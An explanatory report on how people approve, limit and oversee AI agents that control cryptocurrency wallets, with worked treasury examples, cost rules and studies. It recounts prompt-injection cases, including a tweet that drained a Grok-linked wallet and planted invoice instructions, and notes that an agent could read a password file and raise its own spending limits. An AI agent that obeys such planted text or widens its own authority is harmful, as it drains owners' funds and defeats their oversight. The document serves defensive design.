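# Human approval and oversight of AI agents in decentralised finance and Web3

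## How an AI agent makes a blockchain transaction, and where a person can step in

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. If one of those tools is a cryptocurrency wallet, the agent can pay bills, trade, borrow and lend without a bank or broker. Decentralised finance (DeFi) consists of financial services that run as programs on public blockchains, while Web3 is a looser term for blockchain applications in general. Human oversight here means that a person can approve, delay or stop a transaction before it takes effect. The owner is the person or organisation whose funds the agent uses. The reviewer is the person who must approve or reject a transaction, and may be the owner. A checkpoint is any point on a transaction's path where the reviewer can act.

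Human checks have to come early because a mistaken transaction usually can't be reversed. In February 2026, a stranger asked for a small donation from Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent built by the OpenAI employee Nik Pash, and the agent sent him every token it held. The tokens were worth $441,000, according to the OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026). The donation should have been about $300, according to SolanaFloor's *AI Agent Accidentally Gifts Entire 441K Memecoin Holdings*.

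### Keys, contracts and loans

A blockchain is a ledger whose participants each keep a copy, agree on new entries by a fixed procedure, and add them in blocks, each cryptographically linked to the one before. An account has a private key, a secret number that its holder uses to sign instructions. A wallet is the software or device that keeps the key and produces the signatures. The Ethereum project's guide *Transactions* describes an ordinary account as one that a human manages, but the network checks the signature and cannot determine whether a person or a program produced it. Any requirement for human consent must therefore apply before signing or be part of the account's own rules.

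A smart contract is a program stored on the blockchain that runs when a transaction calls it. Smart contracts can hold funds, and most tokens are just contracts with a list of balances. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers back stablecoins with ordinary money, cryptocurrency or an algorithm, and any of these designs can fail to keep the fixed value. Before a contract can collect tokens from a wallet, the wallet normally has to give it a token allowance, which is permission to move up to a set amount. Wallets often label this step an "approval", but it is different from a person approving an agent's action. An allowance remains in place after the transaction it was granted for, unless the contract uses it up or someone cancels it.

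A swap exchanges one token for another, usually through a contract that holds a pool of both. In the simplest design, the contract keeps the product of its two reserves constant. If a pool holds 1,000 ether (Ethereum's own currency) and 2,000,000 stablecoins, the price starts at $2,000 per ether. A trader who sells 10 ether to the pool receives about 19,802 stablecoins before fees, rather than 20,000, because the sale itself lowers the price. Traders therefore set a minimum they will accept, and the swap fails if the pool would pay less.

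Lending contracts work on collateral. The borrower deposits one asset, takes out a smaller value of another, and has to keep the gap wide enough. Aave's *Health Factor*, from the documentation of a large lending protocol, gives the measure:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) ÷ value of debt

Once a loan's health factor falls below 1, anyone may liquidate it by repaying some or all of the debt and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus. The borrower loses the bonus and has sold collateral at a bad time. Under Aave's rules, a liquidator can repay up to half the debt while the health factor is above 0.95, and all of it at 0.95 or lower. Very small positions can be liquidated in full straight away. Aave V4 also allows liquidation once the health factor falls below 1, according to Aave's guide for liquidators.

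### A small treasury

Everything that follows uses one invented example, a small organisation that keeps a treasury on Ethereum. It has deposited ether worth $150,000 as collateral and borrowed $75,000 in stablecoins against it, with a liquidation threshold of 80%. It also holds $50,000 in stablecoins for running costs. An AI agent pays the invoices, swaps tokens when the organisation needs a different one, and manages the loan to avoid liquidation.

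The health factor is 150,000 × 0.8 ÷ 75,000, or 1.6. Ignoring interest, it reaches 1 if the price of ether falls 37.5%, which cuts the collateral to $93,750. Under Aave's rules, half the debt could then be liquidated, or all of it after a fall of about 40.6%. If the bonus were 5%, the organisation would lose up to $1,875 if half the debt were liquidated and $3,750 if all of it were, on top of its loss from the fall in ether's price. It could survive either penalty. An agent that sends the $50,000 to the wrong address does far more damage than one that reacts too slowly to protect the loan, which people can easily forget when they argue for speed.

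### One transaction from goal to settlement

Suppose the organisation has instructed the agent to bring the health factor back to 1.5 whenever it falls to 1.2. One night the price of ether drops by 25%, which reduces the collateral to $112,500 and the health factor to 1.2. A further price fall of one sixth would trigger liquidation.

**Goal.** The instruction is the first checkpoint, and the only one that takes no time during the emergency. A person chose the two numbers and could also have set how much cash the agent must keep for invoices. Repaying with all $50,000 would protect the loan against a 79% fall from the original price but leave nothing to pay suppliers.

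**Plan.** The agent reads prices and the state of the loan, then picks a remedy. Repaying $15,000 restores the health factor to 1.5, while adding collateral instead would require $28,125 of ether. A reviewer who sees the plan at this stage can reject a poor choice before there is a transaction to sign. However, a plan that looks sensible may rest on false prices or malicious text. An agent that reads web pages or messages may treat an instruction planted in them as its owner's, an attack known as prompt injection. Nothing at this stage guarantees that the eventual transaction will match the plan.

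**Construction.** Software turns the plan into exact instructions, in this case a token allowance of $15,000 for the lending contract and a call to its repayment function. A reviewer can now check the destination and the amounts if the wallet translates the instructions into plain language (clear signing). Otherwise, the reviewer sees each instruction as a string of hexadecimal characters, of which the first four bytes identify the function, and has to approve it without knowing what it does.

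**Simulation.** The wallet or a separate service runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state. The result should show stablecoins falling from $50,000 to $35,000, debt falling from $75,000 to $60,000, and no remaining allowance. This is the best evidence a reviewer will get before deciding, because it shows the transaction's effects rather than the agent's description of them. A simulation of the Lobstar Wilde transfer would have shown a balance going to zero. However, a simulation holds only for the state it was run on, and prices can change while the reviewer is reading the result.

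**Policy check.** A policy engine, which runs outside the language model, applies fixed rules to allow the transaction, refuse it or escalate it to a reviewer. It might allow a repayment to the known lending contract but escalate any payment to a new address. A person writes the rules beforehand and reviews the escalated transactions.

**Signing** is the last stage at which a person can be certain of stopping a transaction by refusing it. If the agent has sole use of an unrestricted key, it can sign without a person's approval, even if its interface displays a confirmation button. The owner can require a second signature from a person, commonly through a multisig account, or limit the agent's powers with a smart account, a wallet that is itself a program and can give the agent a temporary session key with narrow permissions.

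The signed transaction then goes to the network. According to Cyfrin Updraft's *The Lifecycle of a Transaction*, nodes check the signature and the balance and place the transaction in a waiting pool, and every 12 seconds the protocol selects a validator to propose the next block. An owner who spots a mistake can sign a replacement with the same serial number and a higher fee, but this works only if a validator includes the replacement instead of the original. Few people alerted by a phone notification will act in time. Because the waiting pool is public, other traders can also see a large swap coming, buy just before it and sell just after, which leaves the agent with the worst price its stated minimum permits.

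**Settlement.** A validator includes the transaction in a block, and the network finalises that block about 15 minutes later. After that, according to *Transactions*, only an attack on the whole network costing many billions of dollars could change it. No bank can reverse the payment, so money sent to the wrong person comes back only if that person chooses to return it. A reviewer can still protect later transactions by comparing the outcome with the intention, cancelling leftover allowances and stopping the agent from acting again.

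*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 studies, systems and standards, divides an agent's transaction into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify. This finer division is more useful for deciding where a person should step in, because most of the checkpoints worth having fall within the authorise stage.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before it goes ahead, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. The difference matters more on a blockchain, because a transaction can be included in a block within seconds of being signed. A person watching a live feed of the treasury's payments is on the loop for the agent's conduct over the week, but can only observe each individual payment, not stop it. To be on the loop for a single transaction, they need someone to build in a compulsory delay before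 it executes.

When a transaction needs a person's approval, nothing happens until the reviewer responds. If the reviewer is asleep when the loan's health factor reaches 1.2, the organisation could face liquidation if ether falls by another sixth before morning. With an invoice, the same delay only means that the supplier is paid late.

When payments are very small, a person cannot sensibly review each one and can only set a budget and look at totals. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose figures run to 1 September 2026, reports 432,913 payments on the blockchain Base made through one implementation of x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for web services in stablecoins. The median payment was $0.0012. All the payments together moved $130,171, much of it the same money passing from address to address on a single day, and the number of payments per month fell from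 240,098 in March 2026 to 1,098 in August. The count covers one implementation on one blockchain and is a lower bound, but it gives little support for the idea that large sums already depend on machine-to-machine payment.

### Five patterns of authority

Alqithami sorts the ways of connecting an agent to a blockchain into five patterns, in rising order of the agent's authority.

| Pattern | What the agent may do | What the person still does |
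|---|---|---|
| Read-only analysis | Query blockchain data and report on it | Decides, builds the transaction and signs it |
| Simulation and intent generation | Draft a transaction and show its simulated result | Reads the preview, then signs or refuses each transaction |
| Delegated execution | Transact within limits that a smart account enforces | Sets the limits, watches, and revokes the authority if necessary |
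| Autonomous signing | Build, sign and submit without consent to each action | Writes policy in advance, responds to alerts, operates the kill switch |
| Multi-agent workflows | Propose, check and execute through separate agents that must reach a quorum | Designs the roles and voting rules, and inspects the record |

Humans approve each transaction in the first two patterns but not in the third. Alqithami argues that this changes because consent to every action becomes a bottleneck and makes routine, low-risk work tedious. The argument is persuasive for a fund that rebalances hourly, but much weaker for a treasury that handles a few invoices a week.

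The early patterns also carry risks. A read-only agent fed false data can persuade a person to make a ruinous trade, and the safety of a drafted transaction depends on whether the preview is accurate and the reader understands it. Delegated execution replaces a person's review of each transaction with limits on how much a compromised agent can lose. Alqithami gives the example of a $100 daily spending cap. The weak point is then how the permissions are written. A rule that names a trusted contract but not the permitted functions may let the agent call a function that the owner did not intend to allow.

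The survey describes autonomous signing inconsistently. Alqithami first calls the agent's authority full but "policy-constrained" and requires layered checks before each signature. In a later comparison, he writes that security in this pattern depends more on design, testing and monitoring than on controls over individual transactions. These are very different products for an owner, who cannot tell from the label or the technology alone which one is on offer. For example, the survey presents threshold signing, in which several parties each hold a share of a key and a minimum number must take part, as typical equipment for autonomous agents. But if one required share is on the owner's phone, as Alqithami suggests elsewhere, the same equipment keeps a human in the loop.

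In a multi-agent workflow, one agent proposes a transaction, others vote on its risk, and another executes it. The approvals all come from software unless the designer gives a person a vote or a veto. Agents built on similar language models may share blind spots, a danger that Alqithami raises in his discussion of correlated failure. If they do, a unanimous vote adds little assurance.

For significant sums, he advises starting with drafted transactions or delegated execution and widening the agent's authority as experience accumulates. This is his judgement from a literature review. He does not compare losses under the five patterns, and he leaves each operator to decide what counts as significant. An owner can use different patterns for different tasks. For example, the treasury could use drafted transactions for invoices to new suppliers and delegated execution for loan repayments.

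### Agents, bots and independence

Software was trading on blockchains long before language models could. Aave, for example, describes liquidation as highly competitive and says success often requires custom-coded bots that watch loans and race to act first. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) calls these older systems rule-bound because they execute a set strategy and do not typically reason about open-ended tasks. A person can read a bot's rule and work out in advance what it will do when a loan's health factor is 1.2. This is harder with a language model because its output can vary between runs on the same input, and text from outside can change it.

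Many products sold as agents fall in between. In *SoK*, a systematisation of knowledge on the subject, Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues (2025) distinguish agents that answer questions, agents that carry out explicit instructions such as a named swap, and agents that pursue a goal over many steps, which they considered largely experimental at the time. The treasury's agent does all three. Its invoice work needs a language model because invoices arrive as documents in many different formats. Loan protection does not, because a bot can follow a rule such as "at 1.2, repay until 1.5". Using a bot also removes a source of unpredictability from the job where waiting for a reviewer does the most harm. The bot still needs limits. Gong counts even a simple script as a financial agent if it can move assets, which seems right because the danger comes from the power to spend.

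*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a wallet does not make an AI agent autonomous, although marketing for agent wallets often claims it does. The paper separates two meanings of the word. An AI system is autonomous when it acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following a fixed program, while a smart contract is autonomous when nobody can tamper with it or shut it down. A wallet provides neither kind of autonomy. It automates transactions, so the agent can make them without asking, but the operator can still switch off the server the agent runs on.

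Switching off the treasury's agent does not withdraw a transaction already in the waiting pool or cancel an allowance granted last month. It also leaves the loan open, at whatever health factor it had, with nobody monitoring it.

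## Deciding which actions need a person

General advice on AI agents often calls for human approval of irreversible actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical rule that an agent should pass an action to a person if its chance of success is below a set level, it is irreversible, or it costs more than a set budget. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, also lists high-stakes and irreversible actions as examples of actions for which organisations should require human approval. Irreversibility is almost no help in choosing which blockchain payments need approval, because nearly all of them are irreversible. If an owner applied the advice literally, a person would have to approve even payments of a tenth of a cent. Owners therefore need other criteria for deciding which irreversible payments require approval.

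### What makes an action risky

The possible loss matters most, and it can differ widely from the amount that leaves the wallet. If the treasury's agent grants a malicious contract an unlimited token allowance, no money moves, but the contract could later take all $50,000 of the stablecoins. If the agent repays $20,000 of the organisation's own loan, a large sum moves but the organisation is no poorer. A limit on amounts can therefore miss the allowance and catch the repayment. MetaMask, a widely used wallet, lets an agent's owner limit the total value that leaves the wallet in any 24 hours. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the total covers transfers, swaps and deposits but not signatures, such as those for Permit2, that can authorise someone else to move the holder's tokens.

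Even on a blockchain, some actions are easier to reverse than others. The organisation can cancel an unused allowance or withdraw spare collateral on its own. It can undo a swap by swapping back, though it pays fees twice and bears any change in price. A supplier may return an overpayment, but a stranger who receives money by mistake probably won't.

A new recipient deserves more suspicion than a familiar one, because misread invoices, planted instructions and forged addresses all tend to result in a payment to an address the wallet has never paid before. A contract the agent has never called, or an unfamiliar function of a known contract, deserves the same suspicion. A payment to a familiar recipient may also be unusual, for example if a regular supplier's bill is five times the normal amount or arrives twice in one week. A policy engine can compare each payment with the supplier's history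 without a language model.

Some actions widen the agent's own authority, such as adding an address to the list of permitted recipients, raising a spending limit or extending a session key. These actions cost nothing at the time, but they can lead to losses later by letting harmful transactions pass every check. MetaMask's *Trading modes* describes a sensible rule under which the owner must approve a switch to the looser of the wallet's two modes, while a switch to the stricter one takes effect at once.

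This works only if the agent cannot give the consent itself. WAIaaS, an open-source wallet program for agents, allows policy changes only with a master password. However, its instructions let an agent install the program without a human, which leaves the password in a file that later commands read automatically. Until the owner changes the password and deletes the file, an agent that can read the file could presumably change its own limits.

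Urgency is the only criterion that counts against asking a person for approval. A loan repayment, unlike an invoice, may not be able to wait a day for a reviewer.

### Five possible responses

A policy engine can execute a transaction, execute it and notify the owner, delay it, hold it for a reviewer's approval, or reject it. A delayed transaction goes ahead unless someone cancels it, whereas one held for review needs approval, so the choice between them depends on what should happen if nobody responds. A notification comes too late to stop the payment it reports, but it may prompt the owner to stop the next one. Rejection suits actions that no reviewer should be able to approve, such as an unlimited allowance for an unknown contract.

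Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns that agents may stall indefinitely if an approval request has no time limit. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. The safe default depends on the action. If nobody responds, an agent should leave an invoice unpaid, but it should probably make a repayment when the request is to protect a loan.

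For the small treasury, the responses might look like this:

| Proposed action | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a regular supplier's usual $80 bill | Execute | Small, familiar and expected |
| Repay the organisation's own loan, within preset limits | Execute and notify | Little can be lost, and waiting is dangerous |
| Pay a regular supplier $900 instead of the usual $600 | Delay | Familiar recipient, unusual amount |
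| Pay a new supplier, borrow more, or withdraw collateral | Ask | Unproven recipient, or greater risk to the loan |
| Raise the agent's own limits, or grant an unlimited allowance | Refuse | The loss could reach the whole treasury |

Many products decide whether a payment needs a person's approval based mainly on its amount. *4-Tier Security Model*, a post by Wallet Guy promoting WAIaaS, gives an example configuration. The wallet executes payments of up to $100 immediately. It also executes payments of up to $500 immediately, but notifies the owner. It holds payments of up to $2,000 for 15 minutes, during which the owner can cancel, and anything larger waits for the owner's signature. The configuration also sets a daily cap of $5,000. Rules separate from these four tiers block any token or contract the owner has not listed.

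An owner who sets only these dollar tiers will direct the reviewer's attention to the wrong places. The agent could send $100 to a stranger without anyone being notified, while a $20,000 repayment of the organisation's own loan would need a signature and would also exceed the daily cap. The owner can correct both faults with WAIaaS's further rules for recipients, permitted hours, payment frequency and loan size.

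### When a request is worth its cost

The dollar limits can be set with simple arithmetic. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong action, and L the loss if it goes ahead. Each request costs c in the reviewer's time and an expected w in delay.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is p × L. If it asks, the reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the mistakes, so the expected cost is p × (1 − d) × L + c + w. Asking is cheaper when

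p × d × L > c + w

and the threshold is therefore a possible loss of (c + w) ÷ (p × d).

Suppose the agent gets one payment in 200 wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of mistakes, and each review costs $3 in labour and $1 in delay. The threshold is then $4 ÷ 0.0035, or about $1,140. Each of the other rows below changes one of these numbers.

| Case | p | d | c | w | Ask when the possible loss exceeds |
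|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payment | 0.5% | 0.7 | $3 | $1 | about $1,140 |
| Inattentive reviewer | 0.5% | 0.2 | $3 | $1 | $4,000 |
| New recipient | 5% | 0.7 | $3 | $1 | about $114 |
| Urgent action | 0.5% | 0.7 | $3 | $200 | about $58,000 |

The inputs are all invented, but the table shows how the criteria work. New recipients and unusual actions raise p, irreversibility and any widening of the agent's authority raise L, and urgency raises w. The least intuitive result is that an inattentive reviewer, who catches few mistakes, is worth consulting less often. This is a good reason to improve the review before adding more requests.

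DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove a simpler version of the rule, in which the reviewer is always right and waiting costs nothing. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) accounts for the reviewer's reliability in a model where a "junior" AI agent can hand its task to a "senior". Once the junior has finished, it should hand over only if its chance of being right is below q − γ ÷ L, where q is the senior's reliability, γ the cost of handing over and L the stakes. A junior that is right 99.5% of the time should therefore never hand over to a senior that is right 99% of the time, however large the stakes.

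That result applies when the senior's answer replaces the junior's, whereas a treasury reviewer should check the payment for mistakes rather than work out the invoice again. The rule above also doesn't account for reviewers sometimes refusing good payments. If a reviewer wrongly refuses 2% of good payments and each refusal costs $50 in late fees and apologies, the right-hand side grows by about $1 and the threshold rises to about $1,430.

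### A model's confidence is a poor estimate of error

The threshold depends on p, the agent's error rate, which nobody knows. A treasury that pays three invoices a week has about 150 results after a year, and an agent with a true error rate of 2% would have about a 5% chance of getting them all right. A year without errors therefore can't establish whether the right threshold is closer to about $290, the figure for a 2% error rate, or about $5,700, the figure for 0.1%.

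An agent's confidence seems a poor basis for deciding which actions need a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks, using another agent built on the same model to estimate whether each finished solution was correct. With Gemini 3 Pro, the average predicted success rate was 77%, and the actual rate was 22%. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the figures were 73% and 35%. The estimates also barely separated correct solutions from incorrect ones, scoring between 0.51 and 0.58 across the three models on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

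Consulting several models may not help. When Kaddour and colleagues had all three models predict success or failure before the work began, the models agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Telling the judge to look for faults reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. The companies behind these models have since released stronger ones, which should fail less often but aren't necessarily better at recognising their failures.

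*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a more useful signal in models' confidence at the final step of a task. Five models stated their confidence at every step of long web-research tasks. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks ended in success. Their confidence at the final step was still too high, but it was usually higher for successes than for failures, scoring 0.85 on the same scale. A payment agent could similarly report its confidence after preparing a transaction and before anyone signs it.

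A confidence cut-off can miss many failures, so high confidence is a poor reason not to ask a person. When Li and colleagues flagged every task with a final confidence below 80%, about 95% of the flagged tasks were failures, but the flags caught only 46% of all failures. Overall, 62% of the tasks failed. If the same detection rates held for a payment agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time, roughly one flag in 18 would mark a real mistake. It would then be worth asking about a flagged payment if the possible loss exceeded about $100. For an unflagged payment, the threshold would rise only from $1,140 to about $2,000.

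Training can improve the signal without removing this limit. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small model in text-based environments, with rewards for stating confidence that matched its eventual results. The model got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. A similar agent in the treasury might learn that it often misreads scanned invoices, yet not notice when it has misread a particular one.

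Leaving the decision to the model creates another problem, because models differ in how readily they ask. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate their predictions were likely to be, then let them act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when its accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so at about 91%. An owner who swaps one model for another may therefore change the approval policy without meaning to. After the researchers trained one model to work through the cost calculation, it made the right choice almost every time. When they withheld the accuracy figure, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time, because it could not reliably estimate the figure itself. A policy engine can do the same calculation without training.

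### Attackers choose the amount

An error rate describes accidental mistakes, but an attacker who has planted an instruction in an invoice can make p close to 1 for a particular payment without lowering the agent's confidence. At p = 1, with the other routine figures unchanged, asking a person would be worthwhile for any loss above $6. The policy engine can't detect that p has changed, so it keeps applying the $1,140 threshold.

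The attacker can keep each payment below that figure. Forty-five payments of $1,100 would take $49,500 of the treasury's $50,000. A limit on the running total helps, which is why both MetaMask and WAIaaS count spending per day as well as per transaction. But under the example settings in Wallet Guy's post, 50 payments of $100 a day would use up the $5,000 daily cap without triggering a notification, and would empty the account in ten days.

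Restricting recipients closes more of this gap than lowering the threshold, since most thefts need an address that the organisation has never paid. The treasury could require approval for the first payment to every new address, whatever the amount, and apply the cost rule only to approved addresses. It would have to treat a supplier's changed payment address as new. The list of approved addresses does not protect against a dishonest supplier already on it, so the treasury still needs the running total.

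### When waiting is the greater danger

Suppose the engine asked a reviewer for permission to repay when the loan's health factor reached 1.2, and nobody answered. Ether has now fallen 30% from its original price. The collateral is worth $105,000, so the health factor is 105,000 × 0.8 ÷ 75,000, or 1.12, and a further fall of about 11% would allow liquidation. Restoring the health factor to 1.5 would have taken $15,000 when the engine asked, and now takes $19,000. Repaying $20,000 would raise it to about 1.53.

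The cost of waiting, w, is the chance of liquidation before the reviewer answers, multiplied by the penalty. If the chance of liquidation before morning is one in ten and the penalty is the $1,875 worked out earlier, w is about $190, close to the $200 in the table. The threshold then exceeds all the organisation's cash, so on these figures the agent should repay without asking, even if a mistaken repayment would lose the whole $20,000.

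Liquidators can act as fast as the blockchain adds blocks. At 12 seconds a block, about 50 blocks pass if a reviewer takes ten minutes to answer, and 75 if the delay is 15 minutes. Liquidators race one another, so an owner can't count on a pause between the health factor dropping below 1 and the first liquidation.

Price quotes can go stale from one block to the next. If another trader first sells 20 ether to the pool described earlier, the agent's sale of 10 ether yields about 19,037 stablecoins instead of 19,802. A reviewer should therefore approve a minimum amount, say 19,600, rather than the quoted price. If the sale would yield less than that by the time the approval arrives, the agent can ask again.

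A repayment that can only reduce the owner's debt is a good candidate for advance authorisation, because L is far smaller than the amount repaid. Before the $20,000 repayment, the organisation has $105,000 of ether, $50,000 of cash and a debt of $75,000, which leaves $80,000 net. Afterwards it has $30,000 of cash and a debt of $55,000, so the net figure is unchanged. The money goes to a contract that already holds the organisation's collateral, so there is no new counterparty. If a false price triggers the repayment needlessly, the organisation loses a transaction fee and has less cash available. Borrowing another $20,000 from the same contract would leave the loan less well secured and give the agent more cash to lose.

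The authorisation has to be narrow for this argument to hold. It should name the lending contract, the repayment function and the organisation's own loan, since some contracts let a caller repay somebody else's debt. The token allowance should match the repayment exactly, and the agent should be required to leave a minimum cash balance, perhaps $20,000. The policy engine should also read the health factor directly from the lending contract. If the agent could declare any payment urgent, a planted message about an overdue bill would be enough to bypass human review.

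An agent with other work to do can also benefit from asking sooner, since it can carry on while it waits. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) shows this in a model where several agents share one person, with separate penalties for interrupting that person, for obtaining an answer and for delay. In 864 simulated cases, a method that accounted for how requests delay one another reduced the total penalty by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly, so it concerns only the timing of requests.

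For the treasury, this means asking about an invoice when it arrives, not on the day it falls due. For the loan, the engine could request a decision from a reviewer at a health factor of 1.3, while there is still time to discuss adding collateral instead of repaying, and repay automatically at 1.2 if the reviewer hasn't answered.

### How often to interrupt

In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) considers it reasonable to let an agent spend up to $100 a day without human confirmation if the goal is to avoid large losses. He would also restrict the number of transactions and the data attached to them, because an agent could leak private information through a payment of almost no value. An attacker who stayed within the spending limit for 30 days could take at most $3,000, which most organisations could survive.

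Buterin wants risky actions to require agreement between the human and the language model, with a human override only after extra steps or a delay. He hopes that people and models fail in different ways, so that each catches some of the other's mistakes. This is plausible for known scams, since a model may recognise one that a tired person misses. Requiring agreement helps less if the reviewer relies on the model's summary of the transaction, because a single deception can then mislead both.

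Others argue that frequent approvals defeat the purpose of having an agent. Wallet Guy writes that if you must approve every transaction, you have "built an expensive UI for yourself, not an autonomous agent". For owners who want fewer approvals, MetaMask offers Beast Mode, which removes the limit on outflows and the lists of permitted networks and addresses, and asks for approval only when a transaction looks malicious or risky. If its scanner did not flag a stranger's address, the agent could send that stranger everything in the wallet. Gong makes a better version of the argument, that an agent's value comes from widening the range of actions an owner can safely delegate, not from maximum autonomy.

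At $4 a request, reviewing three invoices a week costs the treasury $624 a year, while reviewing an hourly trade would cost about $35,000, more than a quarter of the organisation's original net assets of $125,000. Frequent requests may also make each review worse. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026), which proposes sorting actions into execute, ask and refuse, makes a similar point, citing older research on alarm fatigue. In the cost rule, d falls as requests increase, so asking about every $20 payment could weaken the check on a $20,000 one.

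People sometimes prefer more interruptions, though. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and Gupta (2025) had 48 participants supervise agents through tasks of several steps and repair their mistakes. Their method placed confirmations partway through the task, at the points where it predicted they would save the most time. Compared with a single confirmation at the end, it reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. The study measured time rather than financial losses, and participants could correct a mistake and redo the work. The case for an early check is stronger on a blockchain, where transactions usually can't be reversed. If the treasury's agent needs to swap tokens to pay a new supplier, it should ask a person to confirm the supplier before it makes the swap.

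## Setting limits that the agent cannot change

The treasury could write its rules into the agent's instructions, telling it to pay only known suppliers and spend no more than $1,000 a day. A language model will usually follow these rules. But it reads them as text, alongside every invoice and message it handles, and it can misapply them or follow other text instead. An unrestricted key makes any such mistake expensive. Alqithami calls a private key a bearer asset because whoever can sign with it controls the funds, whereas a web service can restrict what each of its access keys may do. A reliable limit has to be enforced between the model's decision and the signed transaction, where the agent cannot change it.

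### Two losses in 2026

Nik Pash gave the agent Lobstar Wilde a wallet containing $50,000 and told it to make no mistakes. According to SolanaFloor, Pash wrote that he had focused less on guardrails than on giving the agent desires and autonomy. After a restart, the agent mistook its entire token holding for a small purchase it had just made, and gave it all away. An instruction to keep gifts small would not have helped, because the agent already treated this gift as a small one.

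SolanaFloor valued the lost tokens at $441,000, while *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) put them at roughly $250,000. The recipient reportedly sold them for about $40,000. A cap of $500 per transfer would have blocked the gift at any of these values.

On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot, a bot that makes cryptocurrency transactions on written request, sent 3 billion DRB tokens to an outsider from a wallet linked to xAI's chatbot Grok. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* at about $200,000. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds came back, but their return depended on the recipient.

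According to CryptoSlate, the controls that could have changed the outcome were a list of permitted recipients, a spending limit and human confirmation. The developer also said that an earlier version of the agent had a fixed rule against this kind of request, but that a rewrite left it out. An update can remove any limit that is part of the agent's own software. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours, either of which would stop a transfer of that size. The list of permitted recipients is off by default.

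### A test with and without a fixed check

In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) measured what a fixed check adds to a model's own caution. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people had tried to make an AI agent at a simulated bank break its payment rules. Uchibeke replayed 4,371 of their attempts against 14 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model ran once with its payment requests going straight through, and once with a policy engine checking every request against the rules before any money moved. The model, instructions and payment tool were the same in both runs.

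The main results come from three sets of rules that allowed payments only to listed recipients.

| | Model alone | Behind the fixed check |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| Runs with a payment request | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| Runs with a successful payment | 28,521 | 25,370 |
| Runs with a payment to a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

The models requested payments in about 37% of runs in both conditions, so the check did not work by making them more cautious. It refused only 187 of 25,640 requests, and 148 of those 187 named a forbidden recipient.

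The result of zero violations is less informative than it looks, because Uchibeke counted a violation when money reached a recipient outside the list, and the check refused recipients outside the same list. Any working check would have scored zero. The failure rate of the models without the check, about one run in 550, is more useful, but it depends heavily on who was attacking. All 140 failures came from 24 of the 790 contest sessions, and one session produced 67 of them. Five of the models had no failures, but they might have had some against other attackers.

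A payment to an approved recipient can still be illegitimate. Every request in the experiment followed an attempt at manipulation, and Uchibeke did not judge whether the payments to approved recipients were legitimate. The experiment also included no ordinary customers, so it does not measure how often such a check would block legitimate payments. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, but has released the data and scoring code so that others can recompute the results.

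In a separate test, the rules allowed no payments, but the instructions told the model to call the payment tool and said that a guard would intercept the call. When Uchibeke left out the guard, 5,362 of 22,320 runs included a successful payment, compared with none when the guard was in place. Owners who tell an agent about a safeguard should make sure it exists.

### Accounts that check their own transactions

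On Ethereum, the owner can build limits into the account by using a smart account, whose code determines which signatures it accepts and what each can authorise. Most smart accounts for agents follow the ERC-4337 standard, and its central contract, the EntryPoint, went live on 1 March 2023, according to Alchemy's *What is account abstraction*.

Ethereum's *ERC-4337* sets out the procedure. The agent prepares and signs a "user operation", which names the smart account, the action it should take and the maximum fees. The agent sends this to a bundler, a node that collects user operations from many accounts. The bundler tests whether each operation would be accepted by its account, discards those that fail, and packs the rest into one ordinary transaction addressed to the EntryPoint. The EntryPoint calls each account's validation function, skips at least the operations that fail, and has the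 accounts carry out the rest.

Validation is the important step because the account's code, not the standard, determines what a signature authorises. The treasury's account could accept the owner's key for any action and the agent's key only for loan repayments. It can also set when its acceptance starts and ends. The bundler can delay an operation but cannot alter it, since the signature covers its contents. The standard allows an account to enforce limits but sets none itself. If the account's code accepts the agent's key for everything, the agent has as much power as it would over an ordinary account.

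An owner who wants to keep an existing address can upgrade an ordinary account with EIP-7702. The owner signs an authorisation that points the account to a contract already on the blockchain, and the account runs that contract's code. A malicious contract could take everything in the account.

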